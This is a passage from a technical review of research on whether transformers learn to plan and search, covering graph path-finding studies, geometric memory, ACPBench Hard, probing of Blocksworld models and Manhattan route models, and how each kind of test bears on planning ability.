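The right training data can also make a difference. Saparov and colleagues (*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, 2024) trained small transformers on graphs given in the prompt, with one-way edges and no loops. The model had to give only the next node on a path to the goal, so it could not learn from easy later nodes. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search before it can tell the right branch from a wrong one.

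They compared three kinds of training data, using 883 million examples of graphs with at most 41 nodes:

- **Random graphs** rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two. A model trained on them did badly on harder problems.
- **Star-shaped graphs** vary in the number and length of their arms. A model trained on them did reasonably well on the balanced graphs described next, but less well on random ones.
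- **Balanced graphs** are built so that simple shortcuts fail and every lookahead is equally common. A model trained on them was nearly perfect on new graphs of all three kinds, including stars.

A transformer can therefore learn the choice that Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed to learn. Saparov and colleagues used more than 4,000 times as many training examples. Their data also mixed short searches with long ones, so the model could probably learn part of the method on easy problems first. Their network could use information from every other token when processing each token, whereas a standard language model can use only earlier ones, so the result doesn't settle the question about ordinary teacher forcing.

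The researchers traced how the trained models solved the problems. At each node's position, a model stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The sets can double in size at each layer. This method accounted for almost all the examples they examined, and they found no sign of it in an untrained network.

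*ALPINE*'s models failed to do this kind of joining with stored paths. Saparov and colleagues trained the model on many graphs, so it could succeed only by learning to merge links, while *ALPINE*'s models could do well on their training paths without learning this.

However, when the training problems had lookaheads of up to 12, the model also solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but none larger. The researchers trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the training problems fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models needed about as many examples as smaller ones.

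Letting the model search step by step helped only partly. Saparov and colleagues trained models to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. *Planning with Transformers* reports more success with a small model that carried out depth-first search in mazes of various sizes. At each step, the model was given only the part of its notes needed for that step.

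Saparov and colleagues conclude that future transformers will not solve search with standard training, though they say much larger models might. Their experiments show that very small models become hard to train on larger graphs, which is weak evidence about models millions of times their size. The competition problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved also give the rules of new graphs, many of them far larger than 41 nodes. Gemini writes long reasoning before it answers, so its success doesn't show that a transformer can search such graphs in a single step.

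### Long paths in a stored graph

Models with a stored graph have done better than the theory predicted. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) returned to the path-star graph but used one fixed graph with up to 50,000 nodes. During training, the model learned every edge separately and practised choosing the right arm for 75% of the goals. The test used the other goals, whose full paths the model had never seen.

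The researchers trained the model only on the first choice, so it got no help from the rest of the path. On unseen paths of 6 to 10 steps, accuracy was far above chance and in some cases reached 100%. Mamba also succeeded. However, models failed to learn this same choice when the graph was in the prompt.

They explain the success by contrasting two ways to store a graph. In what they call associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), a list of numbers that represents it, and a matrix W stores the edges:

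score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

The score is high only if u and v share an edge. To find the right arm, the model has to look up the node before the goal, then the node before that, and so on back to the centre. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves carry the information:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

Nodes near each other in the graph have similar vectors, even if they never appeared together in training. The model can then choose the arm in one step by picking the centre's neighbour whose vector is most similar to the goal's.

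The trained models' vectors had this arrangement, with the first and last nodes of each arm close together. It also appeared when the researchers trained a model on single edges alone, and a little further training on the first choice then gave that model high accuracy on unseen paths. When the researchers kept the vectors fixed during training, the models failed.

It's not obvious why a model would learn geometric memory, since on very small graphs associative memory fit the data too and formed in two training steps rather than about a hundred. The properties of the adjacency matrix A may partly explain it. The entries of A^ℓ count the routes of ℓ steps between nodes, and the strongest patterns in A, its top eigenvectors, dominate A^ℓ even more. A model that stores A mainly through those patterns therefore picks up long-range structure as well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in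 a simple two-layer network but say the question remains open for transformers.

These results contradict any general claim that transformers cannot join paths. The model had seen each link of a test path only on its own, yet it chose the right first step when the goal was up to ten links away. *ALPINE*'s theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers a simplified network with two separate tables of weights and no vectors to rearrange.

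Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that Wang and colleagues found a limit because the latter's models trained only on paths and did not memorise edges separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues included every edge in training as a path of its own, and their next-node model still solved only 31% of problems of degree 3. The path-star models also differed in that they learned each edge in both directions, which was critical on the large graphs, and had extra "pause" tokens that gave them more computation before answering.

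The shape of the graph probably matters too. Of the possible first nodes on a star, the one most similar to the goal is on the correct arm. Similarity is a worse guide on Wang and colleagues' random graphs, because their edges run one way and a node can be close to the target but have no path to it. Blocksworld should suit geometric memory better, because every move is reversible and a model that knows which arrangements are close to the goal can tell which move to make. This is a guess, since Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested only stars and a tree-like variant.

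Geometric memory also depends on training on the same graph long enough to arrange its nodes. A model can't do this for a graph that first appears in a prompt, and it seems to store such relations differently. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about a relation that follows from them. Most models with more than ten billion parameters could infer that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

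Qin and colleagues then copied parts of a model's internal state from one prompt into another. When they replaced the state for "Beth" with the state for "Eve" from a story about a different family, the model answered as though Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had apparently stored the family structure separately from the names. Similar tests indicated that the models mostly kept separate links and joined them when a question required it, instead of building one overall map. Joining two links is much simpler than finding a path through a large graph, but these were general-purpose models not specially trained for the task.

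### Judging moves and judging reachability

A planner has to know which moves are legal now and what those moves can eventually bring about. ACPBench Hard tests these kinds of knowledge separately. It has 1,040 questions drawn from 13 planning domains, with 130 questions of each of eight types. On these questions, Huang and colleagues found signs of two abilities, which they call operational reasoning and structural enumeration.

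They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered in up to three ways: immediately, after writing out its reasoning, or as an agent that could keep notes in files, including lists of visited states and dead ends.

The researchers fitted formulas with one to four abilities to the pattern of right and wrong answers. On answers held back from the fitting, the prediction error was 0.357 with one ability. With two, it was 0.325 if a question required both abilities, and 0.353 if strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. Formulas with three or four abilities predicted slightly better, at 0.321 and 0.319, but two abilities scored best after standard penalties for complexity.

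On the formula's scale, model size had an estimated effect of +4.34 on operational reasoning and +0.07 on structural enumeration. Writing out the reasoning added 1.81 to operational reasoning and subtracted 0.39 from structural enumeration. Keeping notes in files added 1.97 to the first and subtracted 1.19 from the second.

The table shows six of the eight kinds of question. The scores are for Qwen3.5-27B, with written reasoning in every column except the one where it wrote a program:

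| The model must | Main difficulty | Reasoning only | Given a list of what is reachable | Writing a program to list it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| find the first faulty step in a plan | operational | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
| list what an action changes | operational | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
| list every legal action | operational | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| name a fact that can never become true | structural | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
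| name a landmark, a fact that every plan must make true | structural | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| name an action that can never become legal | structural | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

In the Sussman anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark because C starts on top of A, and no plan can move A until C is gone. An impossible action can be harder to spot. In one delivery problem, the right answer was an impossible action, unloading a package from an aeroplane at a place with no airport. The model instead named a flight that was legal from the start. Its answer correctly used the rule that aeroplanes fly only between airports, but it identified the airports from the aeroplane's location instead of from the problem's list.

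Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can use a list of what is reachable but cannot produce one. The best evidence comes from questions about facts that can never become true. On these questions, a complete list raised the score by 13 points, a partial list lowered it to 37%, and irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. When a program written by the model produced a correct list, the model's final answer was always right, but most of its programs described the problem incorrectly.

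The other structural questions fit this account less well. Supplying the list did not improve results on landmarks and barely improved them on impossible actions. Letting the model review its earlier failures and try again, without the list, raised the landmark score to 65.4%. Structural enumeration may therefore be hard for several reasons.

Scores on these questions can rise even when the estimate for structural enumeration is flat. Every question depends on both abilities, so a model that gets better at judging moves can also score higher on reachability. Questions about impossible actions are also a poor measure of progress, since almost every model fails nearly all of them.

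The form of the question also matters a great deal. With written reasoning, models correctly named an impossible action about 3% of the time, but picked one out of four options 69% of the time. They were also much better at identifying legal actions when given options. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding an answer rather than recognising one.

The split resembles the one in *ALPINE*, where models learned the adjacency matrix well but the reachability matrix incompletely. The cause may be different, because the gaps in *ALPINE* came from the paths used in training, whereas the models here had to work out reachability from rules in the prompt.

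Huang and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which they say may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems. One wrong push in Sokoban can make the goal permanently unreachable, so the model presumably has some ability to judge reachability.

### Looking for later moves inside a model

Scores can't show whether a model internally represents later moves when it chooses the next one. Researchers can look for signs of this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity.

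In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) used probes on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They first fine-tuned both on shortest plans for Blocksworld problems with four to six blocks. Each prompt gave the start, the goal and the plan so far, and the model had to name the next block or the place to put it. On the hardest problems, with six blocks and six steps, the models completed 61% and 63% of plans.

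The researchers then probed 400 cases that the models had solved. Probes of the middle and upper layers could predict some of the next few moves before the model wrote them, though less accurately for moves further ahead. The models drew mostly on the goal description and the most recent steps. Probes for the current arrangement of the blocks became less accurate as the plan went on, which fits the earlier evidence that models lose track of where the blocks are.

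Huang and colleagues also found that models can contain information that their answers don't reflect. They tested how well probes and the models themselves could tell whether a proposed answer was correct. The probes were right 66% of the time on average and the models 50%. On questions about what an action changes, the probes were right 88% of the time, so the models often contained the right information and still gave the wrong verdict. The probes were right only about 58% of the time on landmarks and impossible actions. Better prompting may help less there, because the models seem to contain less of the right information.

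Men and colleagues' results are evidence that a model can prepare a few moves in advance, but a probe may detect information that the model never uses. The prompt states the goal, which already reveals a lot about which blocks must move. A model could also prepare moves without searching. If a grey block sits under a white one and has to end up on a black one, moving the white block to the table makes the next two actions easy to predict. A model that had learned only a routine for clearing and stacking blocks could show the same signs of looking ahead.

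## What path-finding results can show about planning ability

The case for treating planning as path-finding had five premises. The last, that findings about path-finding apply to planning, is still open. It claims both that a model can plan if it can find paths in a state graph and that it can't plan otherwise.

Neither passing nor failing the four-block graph task proves whether a system can plan. A lookup table could pass it without planning. Fast Downward, the classical planner that *PlanBench* uses, couldn't attempt it, because Fast Downward reads action definitions and the task supplies only example paths. If someone wrote the 120 edges as PDDL actions, Fast Downward would solve every pair. Results on the graph can still be evidence about planning, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the graph task has in common with planning.

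### Listed graphs and described graphs

A program can receive a graph as a list of every node and edge, or as a description that gives rules for working out the neighbours of any node, as PDDL does. The description can be far shorter. Blocksworld with n blocks has (n + 1)² possible facts: n(n − 1) of the form "x is on y", n each for blocks that are clear, on the table or in the hand, and one for the empty hand. For ten blocks, the description needs 121 facts and four action definitions, while a list would have nearly 59 million arrangements.

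A program can quickly find out whether one node in a listed graph can reach another. A program that guesses each next node needs very little memory, because it has to remember only its current node and the number of steps taken, which takes 14 bits for a graph of 73 nodes. Complexity theorists call this problem NL-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a guessing program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

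The same procedure works on a described graph, but it needs much more time and memory relative to the length of the input. A domain with f facts can have up to 2^f states. Storing one state takes f bits, so the memory grows in proportion to the number of facts, and the number of steps can grow to 2^f. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input, however long it runs. Complexity theorists found a similar increase in difficulty for graphs described by a small circuit that computes whether two given nodes share an edge.

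Bylander's result covers STRIPS problems as a class, but some domains are much easier. In Blocksworld, the unstack-and-rebuild recipe produces a valid plan of at most 954 moves for 477 blocks. It doesn't require the graph, which would be far too large to write out. It does require knowing which block is on which, and that information is in the problem description but would be missing from a list of unnamed nodes.

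A model that finds paths in a listed or memorised graph uses edges that somebody else has worked out. A planner that starts from a description has to work out the edges itself, and in a large domain it can examine only a tiny fraction of them. Success on the graph task is no evidence that a model can work out edges or find a plan while examining so few of them.

### What one token per arrangement leaves out

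A model that sees one token per arrangement has no preconditions to check and no way to notice that two moves are alike. The four-block graph has 120 edges, but if the colours are interchangeable, a hand count gives only six kinds:

| Move (each can also run in reverse) | Edges |
|---|---|
| the top block of a four-block tower goes onto the table | 24 |
| the top block of a three-block tower goes onto the single block | 24 |
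| the top block of a three-block tower goes onto the table | 24 |
| with two pairs, the top block of one pair goes onto the table | 24 |
| with one pair, its top block goes onto a single block | 12 |
| with one pair, its top block goes onto the table | 12 |

A system given facts about blocks could learn the pattern from a few moves of each kind, but node tokens don't show it. If the training paths leave out an edge, the theorem Wang and colleagues prove in *ALPINE* implies that training lowers that edge's weight along with those of the illegal moves, even if the paths include 23 other edges of the same kind.

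The trained model fails for the same reason when a fifth block is added, even if the block sits untouched on the table. A planner working from PDDL could reuse any existing plan, while the trained model would receive tokens it had never seen.

Feng and colleagues give a measure of what it costs to treat nodes as unrelated. They prove that if a feed-forward network with one hidden layer is to recognise the illegal moves in any graph without loops, its width r must grow almost as fast as the number of nodes |V|:

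r = Ω(|V| / log²|V|).

The proof relies on counting. Once the nodes have a fixed order, there are 2^(|V|(|V| − 1)/2) such graphs, and a narrow network can't represent all of them. For 73 nodes, the exponent is 2,628, the number of pairs of nodes that an edge might join. The bound applies to a network that must be able to store any such graph. Blocksworld's graph is very regular, so a network whose input described the blocks should need far fewer units as the graph grows.

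### Why reachability is not enough in Blocksworld

Wang and colleagues' ideal rule picks the next node at random from the current node's neighbours that can reach the target. Every edge in their random graphs leads from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one, so a path built this way reaches the target within |V| − 1 moves. Choosing each move requires only knowing which neighbours can reach the target, and that is enough to avoid dead ends.

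Blocksworld has no dead ends, so there the rule becomes a random walk. In the long run, a random walk on an undirected graph crosses every edge equally often in each direction. The mean number of moves between visits to a node v is therefore

2E / d(v),

where E is the number of edges and d(v) is the number of neighbours of v. With E = 120, this gives:

| Arrangement | Neighbours | Mean moves until the walk returns |
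|---|---|---|
| one tower of four | 1 | 240 |
| a tower of three and a single block | 3 | 80 |
| two towers of two | 4 | 60 |
| a tower of two and two single blocks | 7 | about 34 |
| four single blocks | 12 | 20 |

A random walk that leaves a four-block tower takes 240 moves on average to return to it, although no two arrangements are more than six moves apart. When all four blocks are on the table, a given tower is three moves away. Random moves have a 1 in 252 chance of following the direct route, because the right move is one of 12 at the first step, one of 7 at the second and one of 3 at the third.

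Wang and colleagues' proof that a transformer can follow the rule relies on such a walk eventually reaching the target. The chance of reaching it within the next |V| nodes is at least 1 in |V|^|V|, or about 1 in 10^136 for 73 nodes. This very cautious bound is enough for the proof because the number of steps only has to be finite. The theorem therefore guarantees a valid path, but not one of reasonable length.

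What a planner needs in Blocksworld is distance. If D(t,k) is the fewest moves from node k to target t, a planner at node i can pick any neighbour k for which

D(t,k) = D(t,i) − 1,

and every move brings it closer. Reachability records only whether this distance is finite, and in Blocksworld it always is.

The trained model in *ALPINE* did far better than a random walk. Wang and colleagues compared the average weight of observed pairs with that of unobserved pairs. This comparison can't show whether weights rise as a node gets closer to the target. They say only that their results "at least partially explain" how a transformer plans in Blocksworld. Their explanation covers how the model avoids illegal moves but not how it heads towards its goal.

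Discounting future rewards could fix this in the Q-learning version. Wang and colleagues' 2025 study adds up future rewards at full value, so every legal move in Blocksworld ends up with a score of 1. Q-learning programs usually multiply future rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. The score of a legal move to node k would then settle at γ raised to the power D(t,k), and the highest-scoring move would be the one that leads closest to the goal.

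### Valid routes and faulty maps

A model that writes valid paths may still represent the graph inaccurately. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, whose street graph has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the compass direction of every move. They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on a map with slightly altered distances, and a third on random walks. On new pairs of intersections, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

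Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves are weak evidence of a correct map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, would still make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

They therefore tried harder tests. One checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, as a model with a correct map should. Another sometimes replaces the model's choice with a random legal move, forcing a detour. A driver with a map would find another way, but for the model trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% without detours to 69% when 1% of moves were replaced, and to 8% when 10% were.

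They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of these models and reached a different conclusion about the random-walk model. The table shows their measurements alongside two of Vafa and colleagues' scores. A perfect map would score 1 for shared continuations. An intersection counts as identifiable if the researchers could tell from the activity, at least 90% of the time, that the model was there.

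| Model trained on | Shared continuations | Valid routes, detours at 10% of moves | Identifiable intersections | Streets recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| shortest routes, altered distances | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The random-walk model had an accurate map and used it. Beckmann and colleagues changed the model's internal record of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the correct move from the new position, which it never did without the change.

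The model trained on shortest routes is the better example of success without a good map. It nearly always found the best route, but it got lost after a few detours, and Vafa and colleagues could recover less than a quarter of the streets from its activity. These measurements may understate how much of the map it had learned, since their probe identified the current intersection in 91% of examples.

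Beckmann and colleagues also found that the models track the direction of the goal separately from the map, using what they call a goal compass. When they removed it from the random-walk model, the model still made legal moves but became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Blocksworld similarly requires a model to work out which moves are legal and which of those lead towards the goal.

The Blocksworld graph task in *ALPINE* is easier than the Manhattan one because each token names the current arrangement of blocks, while the Manhattan models write directions and have to work out where they are. It is also better checked. Wang and colleagues examined the learned edges directly, so the claim that their model stored the graph correctly doesn't depend on its accuracy alone.

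### What a failure on the graph shows

A model can also fail with a good map. Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test used pairs of intersections a median of 32 moves apart, but the random-walk model had trained on rides that started about 9 moves from their destination. It made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test rides. That share fell to 2.7% when Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the model's record of its position. This didn't change the map, so part of the failure came from how the model used it.

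In the graph studies, models fail mainly on problems that require joining training paths. Wang and colleagues prove why this happens for a one-layer network that starts with no knowledge, always attends to the target and learns only from finished paths. A large language model differs in all these respects, and changing even one can affect accuracy. Zhong and colleagues, for example, improved accuracy on these problems by having the model predict two nodes ahead.

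The graph models also can't write out intermediate steps, because every token they write counts as a move. In the earlier example with edges from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 1 to 5, the model has to choose between 2 and 5 immediately, and its reachability weights don't record that 2 leads to 4. If it could write out its working, it could list what follows from each node: 5 leads nowhere, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads to 4. That uses only adjacency, which these models learn well, so a model that can search in writing doesn't need a complete reachability matrix.

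Complexity theory also suggests that a limit on immediate answers may not hold for models that write out their reasoning. *ALPINE* reviews earlier work that compares a transformer answering in one pass to a circuit of fixed depth. Under standard assumptions, such a circuit can't solve some problems that an ordinary program solves in polynomial time. A transformer that writes intermediate steps can solve them by simulating the program. Finding a path in a listed graph is no harder than these problems. However, these results only show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, and training may not find those weights.

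Planning from a description is harder, and a reasonable amount of written working wouldn't be enough for the worst cases. The same limit applies to classical planners, so it gives no reason to think language models in particular can't plan.

The proposed limit also fits poorly with the best models' current performance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 31 of 45 Blocksworld problems with scrambled names, some of which had far too many states to list. It had the rules in its prompt and wrote long reasoning before answering, neither of which the graph studies tested.

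The limit is more likely to apply when a model has learned related facts separately during training and has to combine them without writing out intermediate steps. Zhong and colleagues begin their paper by noting that large models still struggle to learn transitive relations, such as inferring that A leads to C because A leads to B and B leads to C. An assistant that has learned from separate documents which tool feeds into which could have this difficulty if it has to name the first tool immediately. Finding out whether a particular large model has it would require testing that model.

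### What small models can explain

Wang and colleagues claim less than some of their wording suggests. They call the graph task a simplified version of Blocksworld, and they leave for future work the question of "whether, and how" transformers turn concrete tasks such as moving blocks into path-finding. A large part of the fifth premise is the assumption that they do. They also leave written reasoning, backtracking and graphs that the model hasn't seen before for future work. In the 2025 study, they acknowledge that models such as o1 can solve problems of this kind, and say that nobody yet understands how.

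The small models are most useful for explaining how training produces a particular behaviour. The 2025 study derives a loss of variety under policy gradient, which other researchers had already reported in full-sized language models. It also offers a reason why reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, which others had observed in larger models too.

Such agreement makes an explanation more plausible without confirming it, because a large model could lose variety for some other reason. Finding the same mechanism at a larger scale is better evidence. In their study of multi-token prediction, Huang and colleagues worked out how a two-layer network traces a path backwards from its end. They then found the same attention patterns in a standard transformer with eight layers and eight heads, on graphs with five branches instead of two. That network is still tiny compared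 with GPT-4, and the graphs had the same simple shape in both cases.

The Manhattan study's random-walk model has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its routes are lists of directions, with no token naming the intersection at each step. Beckmann and colleagues could still find the map inside the model, edit its representation of its position, and separate its knowledge of streets from its sense of direction. Researchers could try the same methods on a model that reads Blocksworld rules and writes actions, to test whether it represents block arrangements and their distances to the goal. This test would keep the parts of planning that are removed when tokens name the nodes.

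### What each kind of test supports

The four kinds of test differ in what the model knows beforehand and what it has to work out, so the same score means different things in each.

| Test | What success supports | What failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Named blocks**, with the rules in the prompt | The model can produce valid plans in Blocksworld. It may be following a familiar recipe without searching. | The model can't reliably carry out even a simple procedure with that prompt. It may have misread the problem, lost track of the blocks or put actions in the wrong order. |
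| **Obfuscated blocks**, with the rules in the prompt | The model can apply stated rules without help from familiar words. It may still have recognised Blocksworld from its structure. | The model depends on familiar names, or had too little room to work without them. It may still have a real method for ordinary Blocksworld. |
| **A prompted graph**, with a new list of edges each time | The model has a method for finding paths in unfamiliar graphs of about the sizes tested. It has not shown that it can work out edges from rules. | That training method or answer format did not produce a reliable search. This is weak evidence about models that write out their reasoning. |
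| **A memorised graph**, learned from example paths | The model has stored the edges it needs and enough about each target to connect new pairs of nodes. It has not shown that it can read rules or handle an extra block. | The training left gaps in what the model stored, or the model can't combine what it stored without working. It might still plan well from rules in a prompt. |
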